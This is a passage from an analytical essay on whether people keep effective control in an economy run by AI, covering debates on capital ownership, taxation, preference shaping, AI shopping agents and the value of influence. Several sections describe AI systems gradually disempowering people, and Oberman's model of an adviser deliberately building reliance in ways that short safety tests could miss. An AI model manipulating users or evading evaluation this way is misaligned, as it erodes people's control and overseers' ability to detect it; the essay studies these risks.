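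His fallback is taxation. If AI systems earned well above their running costs, governments could take more than half of that income and give it to people. They could also give everyone a stake, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns, so nobody's income would depend on a new political decision every year. The commenter thought that AI income would be as hard to tax as corporate income, because a machine can blur the line between its own consumption and business investment. Davidson agreed that this was a distinctive way for the economy to shift towards what AI systems prefer, and that it would avoid tax. The same ambiguity makes the 1,650 units hard to classify in national accounts.

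Davidson argues persuasively that people need not lose their income once they stop working. Economy B fully fits his argument because people own every share, but that doesn't settle how much those shares allow them to do.

### Nominal and effective control

The hundred people have nominal control in both economies, meaning that they hold the legal title or office. They have effective control, meaning that they can change what is done, only in Economy A.

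Kulveit's reply to Davidson relies on this distinction. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from customs collectors dating back to about the 13th century. The king once had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer has much say in what it collects or how the money is spent. Firms run by AI could likewise credit income to people who have little say in how the firms earn or use it. Kulveit also doubts that the few dozen people at the top of large states and companies really control them. He thinks the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the institution.

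Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after trying to rule against Parliament. James II tried again and was deposed, and later kings gave way peacefully with those examples in mind. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of influence. According to a further comment, medieval kings had never been as powerful as they claimed, since their nobles could remove them. The example shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that power can be lost without anyone noticing. The crown's power also passed to other people, which is closer to what Davidson predicts.

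Davidson asked why officials would let government AI systems bypass them and serve the state, when they could see it happening and change the systems' goals. Kulveit thinks either choice of goal causes trouble. If the systems serve the state as an institution, officials will end up approving decisions they have no real power to change. If the systems serve a particular person, such as the president, a republic turns into a personal dictatorship, which its institutions and citizens would resist. Companies face a similar choice between systems that pursue the company's targets and systems that obey its shareholders. Economy B could come about if companies chose systems that pursue targets.

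Kulveit's other answer is that people who live entirely from capital depend more heavily on the state, which has to enforce their property rights and collect any tax on AI. Davidson replied that property already depends completely on the state, so it is hard to see how that dependence could increase. A commenter answered on Kulveit's behalf that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. This seems right, since consumption in Economy B could fall from 3.5 units a person to almost nothing if the state stopped enforcing shareholders' rights and nobody would pay for human work.

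### Whether people would keep their capital

Davidson also assumes that people would keep owning the capital. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts this even if people start out owning all of it and nobody uses force. He compares these owners to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the governments, and the new industries needed enormous investment. They should have been ideally placed to keep their power, yet within one or two centuries they were a minor force.

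Part of his explanation is that the most valuable capital changed. Factories and railways brought higher returns than farmland, and people who started with a small loan and one mill overtook families with large estates. AI could also create new kinds of capital. Owners could try to protect themselves by buying a little of everything, as index funds do, but much of the growth in such periods comes from new firms that outsiders can't easily invest in.

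There is already some evidence that ordinary people cannot invest in certain AI companies. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, notes that an ordinary American retirement account could not invest directly in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, while the Sultan of Oman could. A commenter on Davidson's post wrote that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic either. Others replied that such restrictions limit AI systems at least as much as people. If so, the restrictions support Davidson's prediction that wealth will be concentrated among well-connected people. Trammell concludes that, with full automation and stable inheritance, a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

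Beren Millidge also expects wealth to leak to AI systems that act on their own account. To prevent this, owners would have to charge every such system the most it could possibly pay. Medieval landlords came close with their tenants because they knew what a field would yield, but nobody can know that about a new industry. Even a small leak adds up. If people lose 1 per cent of their share of all capital in each round of investment, then after n rounds they have

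h = 0.99ⁿ

of it, which is about half after 69 rounds. Faster growth would bring the rounds closer together.

The calculation assumes that nothing flows back. Suppose a tax returns a fraction t of the AI systems' capital to people in each round, while a fraction ℓ of people's capital leaks out. The human share h stops changing when the two flows are equal, ℓh = t(1 − h), which gives

h = t / (t + ℓ)

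With a leak of 1 per cent and a tax of 5 per cent, people's share settles at about 83 per cent. Taxation can therefore stop the decline, as Davidson suggests, but only while the state is willing and able to collect the tax, and Kulveit worries that it may not remain so.

The essay's most relevant argument for Economy B applies even if people keep all their shares. Beren Millidge argues that owners have surprisingly little control over companies even now. Managers know the business and give it their full attention, while investors with money in hundreds of companies have little reason to study any one of them. In his view, ownership mostly protects investors against the worst abuses. Managers that thought faster than the owners, and coordinated better with each other, would leave owners with even less control. People could then lose effective control long before they owned less than half of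 the economy.

One good objection from readers of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong was that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Other readers answered that this average counts only the families that survived. The heirs' wealth is also not evidence that they have power, and the essay itself expects people to live better while their influence shrinks.

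The more serious objection is that if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, owners and managers would have no conflict, and owners would know as much as anyone else. With such systems, aristocrats who held a given share of all capital would in effect have had the same share of industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. Davidson similarly argues that people wouldn't have to rely on index funds, because their AI systems could pick companies for them as venture capitalists do today. He thinks this would fail only if the systems were badly misaligned.

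These replies work if each owner has a loyal system that can get the owner's instructions carried out. A loyal adviser could tell all hundred people in Economy B exactly what the firms were doing with the 1,650 units, but that would help only if the firms had to act on the shareholders' decisions.

### Whether spending would change if the owners wanted it to

The practical test is whether spending would change if the owners as a group wanted it to. In Economy B, any one person can sell some shares to a neighbour and spend the money, so every owner may feel in control. But the hundred people can't all do this at once, because the firms still supply only 350 units of consumption. If everybody tried to sell, share prices would fall and consumption would stay the same.

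The low consumption share can't replace this test, since it is the same in both economies. Anyone who took it as proof of lost control would also face the objection that people may simply have chosen to save. The objection is a strong one, because a standard model of saving can produce the figures in the example exactly. Let ρ be the rate at which people discount the future, so that a higher ρ means less patience. With logarithmic utility, people consume a fraction ρ of their wealth each year, whatever return it earns. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes people richer, and the two effects cancel out. If wealth is K (counting people's skills as part of it) and each unit of it yields A units of output a year, then

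consumption ÷ output = ρK ÷ AK = ρ ÷ A

Suppose people discount the future at 3.5 per cent a year and consume that share of their wealth each year. In the earlier economy, 2,000 units of wealth yield 5 per cent, so output is 100 and people consume 70. In the later one, 10,000 units yield 20 per cent, so output is 2,000 and people consume 350. Consumption falls from 70 to 17.5 per cent of output because the return on investment is four times as high, although people are no less patient and nobody has lost control of anything.

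A high consumption share would not prove that people have control either. Firms that ignored their shareholders might happen to pay out 90 per cent of their profits, and the shareholders would still be unable to change that figure.

The two economies respond differently when people's preferences change. If the hundred people became less patient and ρ rose to 5 per cent, they would want to consume 500 units, but only the firms in Economy A would supply them. Rather than wait for such a change, an investigator could look for past ones, such as a vote for a larger dividend or a decision to cancel a data centre, and check whether the firms complied. A few small concessions wouldn't be enough to show control, because a firm could obey its shareholders on minor matters and still ignore them about the 1,650.

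## Checking whether purchases follow people's own preferences

Suppose the firms in Economy A also write the advice that their shareholders read before each vote. The votes still bind the firms, so spending would change if the shareholders wanted it to. But if the advice is persuasive enough, the shareholders will only want what the firms already planned to do. Similarly, shoppers' purchases can direct what firms produce even when the firms decide what the shoppers want.

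Sellers' influence over preferences is a problem for welfare measures too. Economists infer what people want from what they choose, then use those preferences to judge how well off people are. This method requires preferences that are independent of the seller. Otherwise, the seller can change both what people buy and the preferences used to judge whether they are better off for buying it.

The oat milk example shows what goes wrong. The town's demand is Q = a − 20P litres a day, and the price P is 2 units a litre. Suppose that this time an advertising campaign raises a from 140 to 160, so the town buys 120 litres a day instead of 100. The most the town would pay for Q litres is the area under its demand curve, (aQ − Q²/2) ÷ 20. Its gain is that amount minus the 2Q units it pays.

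| | Gain from 100 litres | Gain from 120 litres | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the town's original tastes (a = 140) | 250 | 240 | −10 |
| By its tastes after the campaign (a = 160) | 350 | 360 | +10 |

The town is worse off by its original tastes, because it now buys 20 litres that it used to value at less than they cost, but it is better off by its new tastes. The sales figures don't show which row to use. An economist who valued each period by that period's tastes would do even worse, reporting a gain of 110 units (from 250 to 360) that comes almost entirely from comparing two different scales.

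### Galbraith and Hayek on learned wants

The best-known version of this worry is the dependence effect, which the economist John Kenneth Galbraith described in "The Dependence Effect", a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958). He argued that as a society gets richer, the process of satisfying wants creates more and more of them. People see what their neighbours have and want it too, and producers deliberately create wants through advertising, which cost about $110 billion in 1987 according to a later edition of the book.

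In Galbraith's view, nobody can then justify more production by pointing to the wants it satisfies. He compared anyone who tries this to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel itself is turning. He concluded that welfare may be no greater when output is higher. If so, the fivefold rise in consumption in Economies A and B could be worth very little. He made an exception for basic needs, since a hungry person doesn't have to be told to want food.

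Friedrich Hayek, another economist, replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961) that Galbraith's premise was true but his conclusion didn't follow. Hayek agreed that hardly any wants are innate apart from those for food, shelter and sex. Nobody wanted novels before they existed, and Hayek wouldn't have developed his taste for Jane Austen by himself. Schools deliberately teach children to like literature. He argued that dismissing learned wants as unimportant would mean dismissing nearly all of human culture.

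Hayek also distinguished between shaping wants and determining them. Producers are part of the surroundings in which people learn what they like, but they compete with each other, and customers learn a great deal from other customers, so no producer can decide what a particular person will want. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could do this, but he thought none could.

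Hayek was right that the origin of a want doesn't determine how important it is. The people who started drinking more oat milk may have discovered something they like. But his defence of consumer choice relies on people hearing from many sources that don't coordinate. Someone who asks a single AI assistant what to read, what to buy and how to vote at the shareholders' meeting hears from fewer sources. If millions of people ask the same assistant, even their neighbours' choices will partly reflect its recommendations. How far one source can change what people want is an empirical question, and Hayek's answer from 1961 may not hold for AI.

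### Preferences that adapt or keep changing

People also adjust their wants without a seller's influence. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book on the subject *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Philosophers call these adjusted wants adaptive preferences. Amartya Sen used the same idea to argue against measuring welfare by satisfaction, because very poor people often learn to be content with little.

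If people in Economy B adapt to losing control, the evidence that they lost it could disappear. Owners who learned years ago that the firms ignore their resolutions might stop proposing any, and eventually stop wanting hospitals. The minutes of shareholders' meetings would then contain no decision that the firms disobeyed, and the owners would honestly say they were content.

Not all adaptation is a loss. Someone who no longer dreams at fifty of becoming a professional footballer is probably better off for it. One way to check whether people have lost something by adapting is to restore the option and see whether they want it again. If the owners learned that their votes now counted and then proposed hospitals at the next meeting, their earlier contentment would look more like resignation.

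Another difficulty, raised by behavioural economics, is that people may not have stable preferences. Shoppers are more likely to pick food at eye level, and they choose richer food when hungry, even for another day. Many economists try to reconstruct the consistent preferences a person would have without such influences. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden objects that there is no reason to think people have consistent preferences underlying their inconsistent choices.

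Sugden therefore ranks the sets of options people choose from, rather than the things they choose. Under his Opportunity Criterion, people are better off whenever they can choose anything they could have chosen before, plus something else. This lets him defend consumer choice without assuming that consumers know what they want or keep wanting the same things.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020), accepts much of Sugden's criticism but thinks his alternative is more radical than that criticism justifies. She defends a method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in which one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If a shopper buys whichever of two milks is at eye level, the method doesn't rank either milk above the other.

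Bernheim and Rangel's method also lets an analyst throw out choices that are clearly mistakes, where a person had the right information but misjudged the options, and would otherwise have chosen differently. Thoma interprets choices as evidence of more basic desires, such as desires for taste, health and a low price. These desires may be too vague to settle every decision. She acknowledges that correcting people's mistakes about how to get what they want is still paternalistic.

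Sugden's criterion ranks Economy A above Economy B because the owners in A have more options. But it would miss persuasion, which affects which option people choose without changing the options they have. The method Thoma defends would catch some persuasion, because an analyst could discard a choice that came from misreading a confusing contract and would draw no conclusion from one that changed with the position of an advertisement. Neither approach would detect that a seller had changed people's basic desires.

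### Delegates that advise and buy

An AI agent is a system that can plan and act with little supervision, for example by comparing products, negotiating a price and paying. When an agent shops for someone, its purchases depend on what it aims for as well as on what the person wants. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to writing a contract. Nobody can list in advance what they would prefer in every situation, so the agent has to fill the gaps and may do so wrongly.

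If u(x) is how good an outcome x is for the person, and v(x) is the score the agent tries to maximise, the person loses

L = u(x_u) − u(x_v)

where x_u is the best available outcome for the person and x_v is the one with the highest score. Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest flight but would happily pay 100 units to avoid leaving at 4 a.m. An agent that takes the request literally books the 4 a.m. flight for 80 units instead of the midday flight for 130. The traveller saves 50 units on the ticket, puts up with a departure they would have paid 100 to avoid, and so loses 50 overall.

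Hadfield and Koh describe a second distortion that affects the whole market. If agents buy the wrong things, prices may stop reflecting what people want. This won't happen if each buyer is a small part of the market and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Say a hundred households each want a litre of oat milk, and each agent orders half a litre too much or too little at random. The total will typically be off by about 5 litres, or 5 per cent. With a million households, the typical error falls to 0.05 per cent, because the combined error grows only with the square root of the number of buyers.

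Mistakes that all the agents share don't cancel out. If every household uses the same AI model and it tends to order a fifth of a litre too much, the town buys 120 litres. To producers, this looks the same as a change in tastes, so farmers plough up pasture to grow oats that nobody wanted.

Agents that depart from their users' preferences don't always hurt consumers. Hadfield and Koh cite work in which such agents push prices down, sometimes by enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes. In that case, welfare would rise even as purchases became a worse guide to what people wanted.

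### The case that agents strengthen consumers

AI agents could also make consumers more powerful. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, start from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that the costs of searching, negotiating and enforcing agreements explain much of how economies are organised. Agents could greatly reduce these costs. They could read every phone contract and find the one that fits how a customer uses the phone, which would hurt companies that profit when customers choose badly. They could also bargain with many sellers at once, and for longer than people have the patience to.

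If agents consistently chose better products, firms would have more reason to make what people want and less reason to spend money persuading them. This would partly reverse Galbraith's dependence effect, because an agent may be much harder to sway with advertising than a person.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, goes further and imagines agents that bargain on people's behalf over things they currently can't buy. If a child has asthma, a parent's agent could charge diesel trucks for using their street, and each truck's agent would decide whether to pay or take another route. Ten thousand residents' agents could form a coalition almost instantly to negotiate with a polluting factory. Krier also suggests bargaining rules under which people do best by stating honestly what something is worth to them.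 With suitable rules, agents might get the hundred people the park that none of them would pay for alone.

Krier expects that even with bargaining, people would still need politics to decide who starts with which rights. He also wants people to decide some community matters by equal votes rather than by money.

Whether purchases follow people's own preferences depends heavily on who runs the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from agents that a platform provides. A platform's agent may have more information about the shop, but it may also steer customers towards what the platform wants to sell. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a comment on their chapter, the economist David Rothschild expects consumers to move towards agents they control themselves. He also warns against comparing agents with a perfect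 shopper instead of a real one, who has limited time and a vague idea of what they want. Even a flawed agent could be a big improvement on a real shopper.

The optimistic case could also fail because platforms can block outside agents and sellers may find new ways to hide the true price. Employers will also struggle to find the right candidate if everyone's agent applies for every job. Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare open.

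Krier relies mainly on competition to keep agents loyal. He argues that if switching is easy, users will soon identify and abandon agents that exploit them. Switching may well be easy, but it is harder to tell which agents are exploitative. As MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out, a customer who is happy with the price an agent negotiated can't see whether it was the best offer, or whether the agent had an incentive to promote sponsored products.

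### What people gained and how satisfied they were

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in a small market with real goods. In December 2025, the company had its AI model Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy or sell, and gave each of them a budget of $100. AI agents then did all the trading, and nobody could intervene. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, a smaller, weaker model.

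The agents were capable traders. In the version whose deals were carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later met to exchange the goods. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which matched his taste but presumably wasn't something he needed.

After the trading, the participants saw their results from all four versions and rated them without knowing which model had represented them.

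| | Difference when the stronger model acted for someone |
|---|---|
| Deals completed | About 2 more per person |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness of deals (4 is fair to both sides) | Almost none (4.05 against 4.06) |
| Satisfaction with deals | Slightly higher, but not statistically significant |

The median item sold for $12, so the price differences were around a fifth of a typical price. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Yet people represented by Haiku rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did.

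Anthropic also asked people to rank the four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If people had chosen by coin toss, at least 17 would have picked Opus about one time in six, so this is weak evidence that people noticed any difference.

The experiment is limited because the participants were all volunteers from the company that made the agents, and the stakes were low. A person might also reasonably prefer the Haiku result, even at a worse price, because it included something they liked. But the participants knew AI well and could see the alternatives, and most customers will have neither advantage. Competition could still work if independent testers compared agents and published the results, although the makers would then have a reason to optimise their agents for the tests.

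### Advice that people rate highly

Most people currently use AI more for advice than for trading. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. Under the study's definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

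One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince them that the forest is worthless scrubland when it is home to endangered species. It could pressure them into putting economic needs ahead of a forest they care about. Or it could draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think. Asking for help is not disempowerment in itself, and neither is losing a skill such as navigating by the stars.

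Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had AI models rate this potential in each conversation, from none to severe. A severe case might involve an assistant confirming a delusion about a government plot, or a user handing over decisions in many areas of life. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message the assistant had written.

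| Type of distortion | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would be 76,000 conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential was also more common in some subjects, appearing in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those on health, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

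Sharma and colleagues studied how users felt about such conversations using a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

When conversations showed signs of actual harm, their ratings depended on the type of harm. People who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations above average. People who had acted against their values or accepted judgements that weren't their own gave ratings well below average, and had often expressed regret. This pattern makes sense because people don't know that their false beliefs are false, but they usually realise when they have sent an embarrassing message.

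Companies use ratings like these to train AI systems, which could reward disempowering answers. The researchers tested this with a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people would prefer. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and found that selecting the answers the model scored highest did not raise or lower the share of disempowering answers by much.

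All of this evidence is short-term and comes from one company's product. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether people later changed their minds or regretted the advice. The people who leave ratings may be unusual, and there is no record of how they would have rated a different answer. The AI models that classified the conversations also made mistakes. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could be because different people were leaving ratings or users had become more open about their problems. Few of these conversations were about shopping, so they provide only indirect evidence about purchases.

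### How reliance can build up

Control might disappear over a long relationship even if no single conversation looks alarming. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who is always free to ignore an AI adviser. Let ε be the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each exchange it becomes

ε_next = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how much the adviser's message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With η at 0.1 and δ at 0.02, someone who begins by ignoring the advice follows it just over half the time after eight exchanges. In the long run, they follow it η ÷ (η + δ) of the time, or about 83 per cent.

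Oberman measures people's power by what they can secure regardless of what the adviser tells them. Suppose 40 of the hundred shareholders in Economy A always vote as their assistant recommends. A resolution against its advice would then need the votes of 51 of the other 60, or 85 per cent. If 50 shareholders followed the advice, no such resolution could pass, although every vote would still count and every shareholder would be free to vote differently.

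An adviser that earns approval in each exchange may have a reason to deliberately make people rely on it. The benefit comes later, so this works only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's worked example, the adviser's best strategy never includes building reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16. Safety tests that use short sessions could therefore miss the behaviour. Erasing the adviser's memory often enough would remove the incentive, but wouldn't undo what it had already steered people into.

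This theoretical result assumes an ideally strategic adviser and doesn't show that existing assistants behave this way. It also assumes that the person's goals stay fixed and leaves changes in those goals to future work, so it doesn't cover the kind of influence that worried Galbraith.

High satisfaction is poor evidence that people are still in control. In Anthropic's market, satisfaction stayed level when people got worse deals, and in the rated conversations it was higher where the risk was greater. Complaints are still informative, since people did object to harm they had noticed, but an investigator can conclude very little from their absence.

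A better check is to change what people ask for and see whether the result changes. Project Deal included a rough version of this: some participants told their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be friendly. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices people had set, the tough instructions made no statistically significant difference to what they paid or received. This could mean that people had little influence over how their agents bargained. But Anthropic doubts that the agents were ignoring instructions, since one participant asked for an agent with the persona of a down-on-his-luck cowboy and got one. Hard bargaining may not have worked very well in that market.

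## Deciding whether influence matters apart from welfare

Suppose an investigator runs all these checks and finds that the hundred people live in Economy B. They are prosperous and content, and one of them asks what is wrong with that. More data on spending or advice would not answer the question, because it is about value. Under welfarism, the view that only people's welfare matters in judging a state of affairs, Economy B is no worse than Economy A unless somebody's life goes worse in it. The main alternative is that influence has intrinsic value (it is good in itself) as well as instrumental value (it is good for what it brings).

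Sen (1987) points out in *Freedom of Choice* that mainstream economics mostly takes the instrumental view. In standard consumer theory, a set of options is worth only as much as the best option in it. If every option disappeared except the one a shopper was going to choose, the shopper would be as well off as before under this theory. The contented owners in Economy B are in this position, since the only investment plan open to them is the one they would have picked anyway.

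This disagreement divides both the left and the right. Sen groups Milton Friedman, who defended free choice mainly because it is so productive, with the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner. He puts James Buchanan and Karl Marx together on the other side because both valued freedom for its own sake.

### Well-being and agency

Sen's best-known example compares fasting with starving. Both people go without food, but the one who fasts could have eaten. If that difference matters, a description of what happened to each person should include what else they could have done. Sen writes x/S for choosing x from a set of options S. The owners in Economy A have x/S, where S includes the hospitals and parks, while those in Economy B have x/T, where T contains only x.

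This changes what counts as an outcome, so an outcome-based measure could distinguish the two economies once someone decided how much better x/S is than x/T.

It also conflicts with a rule that economists use to infer preferences from purchases. The rule is that anyone who picks x from a large set will also pick it from a smaller set that includes x. Sen says he might read *The Times* when every newspaper is available but read none if the government banned the others. An economist would call this inconsistent, but it makes sense for someone who objects to the ban.

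In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen distinguishes two ways of looking at a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. Well-being is how well the person's own life goes, and agency is their ability to advance whatever goals they value, including goals unrelated to their own life. Alkire's *Concepts and Measures of Agency* (2008) gives the example of someone who volunteers late into the evening at a homeless shelter and goes home tired and anxious. Their well-being may have fallen even though they did what they thought important.

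Suppose the owners want to spend 300 units on preserving a remote forest that none of them will visit. They can do this in Economy A but not in Economy B. Their measured well-being might be the same in both, but in Economy B they would have failed at something they cared about.

Sen doesn't accept every goal as a claim on others, and he thinks people's aims need careful assessment before they count towards agency. That is sensible, since some people's goals are cruel, but it means a measure of agency would depend on somebody's judgement about which goals are worth having.

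### When rights conflict with efficiency

Sen showed in 1970 that respect for people's choices can conflict with giving everyone what they prefer. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* starts from the idea that someone who wants pink walls at home should have them, even if most of the neighbours would like them white. Sen then sets three conditions for a rule that ranks outcomes for society: it must work whatever people's preferences are, rank one outcome above another if everyone prefers it, and let at least two people each decide one private matter. No rule can meet all three conditions and always produce a consistent ranking.

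The standard illustration involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
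| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Whether Prude reads the book is his own business, so "nobody" must rank above "Prude". Whether Lewd reads it is his, so "Lewd" must rank above "nobody". But both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so efficiency requires "Prude" to rank above "Lewd". The ranking is therefore circular, according to Econlib's account of the example.

One reply is that the two men could make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't, which both would prefer to Lewd reading it. But someone would have to check that Prude was really reading, and each man would have given up control over his own reading to control the other's. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether preferences about other people's private lives should count.

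The theorem shows that anyone who wants to protect people's control can't rely on efficiency to do so. It doesn't prove that influence has intrinsic value, because a welfarist can reject the condition about private matters. The theorem also concerns matters that belong to one person, such as walls and bedtime reading, while the 1,650 units belong to everybody.

### Living at another's mercy

The political philosopher Philip Pettit extends Sen's account in a way that fits an economy run by AI especially well. In *Capability and Freedom* (2001), he argues that people are free on some matter only if their preference decides it. They must get what they want because they want it, and they must have been able to get something else by wanting that instead.

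He argues that otherwise prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. The contented owners in Economy B fail the test because the firms do what the owners want only as long as the owners want more computers.

Pettit adds that whether people's preferences have any effect must not depend on anyone's favour. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his fortune on his poor subjects. They get excellent teachers, plentiful food, subsidised helicopters and treatment at the best hospitals abroad. Nobody has to accept any of it, and the ruler will very probably continue. Pettit still thinks the subjects lack something important, because all this depends on the goodwill of a ruler who could stop at any time. In a second version, they can make his generosity more secure by flattering him and his favourites, which most people would find repellent.

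This draws on an older, republican idea of liberty, under which a servant with a kind master is unfree because the master could turn unkind. Pettit argues that reformers such as Jeremy Bentham redefined liberty as freedom from actual interference, which let them call women and servants free without overturning the laws on marriage and employment.

The example of the ruler suggests a third economy to compare with Economies A and B. In this goodwill economy, the AI managers build hospitals whenever the shareholders ask, but only because they are well disposed towards people, and no law or vote could make them do it. Outcomes would change if people wanted something else, so people have as much influence as in Economy A, but Pettit would say they are still unfree.

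Someone might answer that it would be enough for a constitution to promise everyone 3.5 units a year for ever, without giving anyone a say over the other 1,650. Pettit considers a similar proposal and doubts that it would work, because an agency strong enough to stop people opting out of a benefit is presumably also strong enough to withhold it. His doubt seems reasonable for human rulers but less clearly so for an automatic arrangement that nobody controls, although people would then be unable to correct its mistakes.

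A harder problem for Pettit is that legal rights also depend on other people's behaviour. The shareholders in Economy A can enforce their votes only while judges and police do their jobs. Pettit accepts that independence from favour comes in degrees. If so, Economy A differs in degree from a goodwill economy with very reliable managers, and how much that difference matters depends partly on how likely each arrangement is to fail.

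### Counting options

If freedom matters in itself, it would help to be able to say which of two situations offers more of it. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu tried to do this in a 1990 paper, *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. They proposed three axioms that look harmless:

- Two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
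- A set of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

These conditions and transitivity together allow only one rule, under which set S offers at least as much freedom as set T exactly when S has at least as many options (|S| ≥ |T|).

By the first axiom, a traveller who can only take the train has as much freedom as one who can only take a red bus. If both can also take a blue bus, the third axiom implies that they are still equally free, so a train and a bus offer no more freedom than two buses that differ in colour. By the second axiom, any two options offer more freedom than any one. Repeating these steps for larger sets shows that, under these axioms, freedom depends only on the number of options.

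Few people would accept this result. It ignores how different the options are, which Pattanaik and Xu recognised as a weakness of their third axiom. The count also depends on how finely the options are divided. The owners in Economy A can move any amount from 0 to 1,650 units to hospitals, which is 1,651 options in whole units and 3,301 in half units. If Economy A sold one brand of oat milk and Economy B sold 4,000, Economy B would count as offering more freedom whether the hospital options were counted in whole or half units.

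The rule also ignores the quality of the options, so three miserable careers count for as much as three good ones. Sen holds that the value of being free to choose between two things depends on how one values those things. But if people's preferences determine how much each option counts, a measure of freedom starts to look like a measure of welfare.

We can still make a simple comparison of the two economies. When the shops in both sell the same goods, Economy A offers more freedom by Sugden's Opportunity Criterion, which requires no counting. The comparison is difficult when each economy offers something the other lacks.

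### What welfarists can reply

A welfarist can agree that influence is extremely useful and still deny that it has any value of its own. Sen provides some of the best evidence for its usefulness. India has had no famine since independence in 1947, although its food supply per person in the 1980s was about average for sub-Saharan Africa. He credits early public action, which newspapers and opposition parties forced on governments that could lose elections. China's government faced no such pressure in 1958–61, and between 16.5 and 29.5 million people died in the famine there.

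Sen's figures also show that influence doesn't guarantee welfare. China's public distribution of food and health care gave it a much lower death rate than India's in normal times. If India had had China's death rate in 1981, about 3.3 million fewer people would have died that year. At that rate, India's extra deaths over nine years would exceed China's deaths in the famine. India's voters and journalists stopped sudden disasters but put much less pressure on governments to end chronic hunger. A consistent welfarist would therefore judge each form of influence by its results, and might sometimes prefer an arrangement that gives people less influence.

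Over a long period, this reasoning still favours Economy A. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that people will need the 1,650 units for something else, the chance of this happening within a century is about 63 per cent. People in Economy B would then be helpless. Kulveit and his co-authors also make a welfarist argument when they warn of absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outcompete people for land and energy.

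Another reply is that if people want influence for its own sake, their utility already includes it. A preference for Economy A over Economy B counts toward utility like any other preference. On this view, welfarism is sound, but the measures that scored the two economies equally covered only consumption and should be improved with better data on what people want.

This reply is correct and narrows the dispute considerably, but it stretches the meaning of welfare. If utility includes every preference, the exhausted volunteer at the shelter has gained welfare by definition, and so has someone who dies for a cause. "Only welfare matters" then means little more than "only what people want matters", which many defenders of influence could accept.

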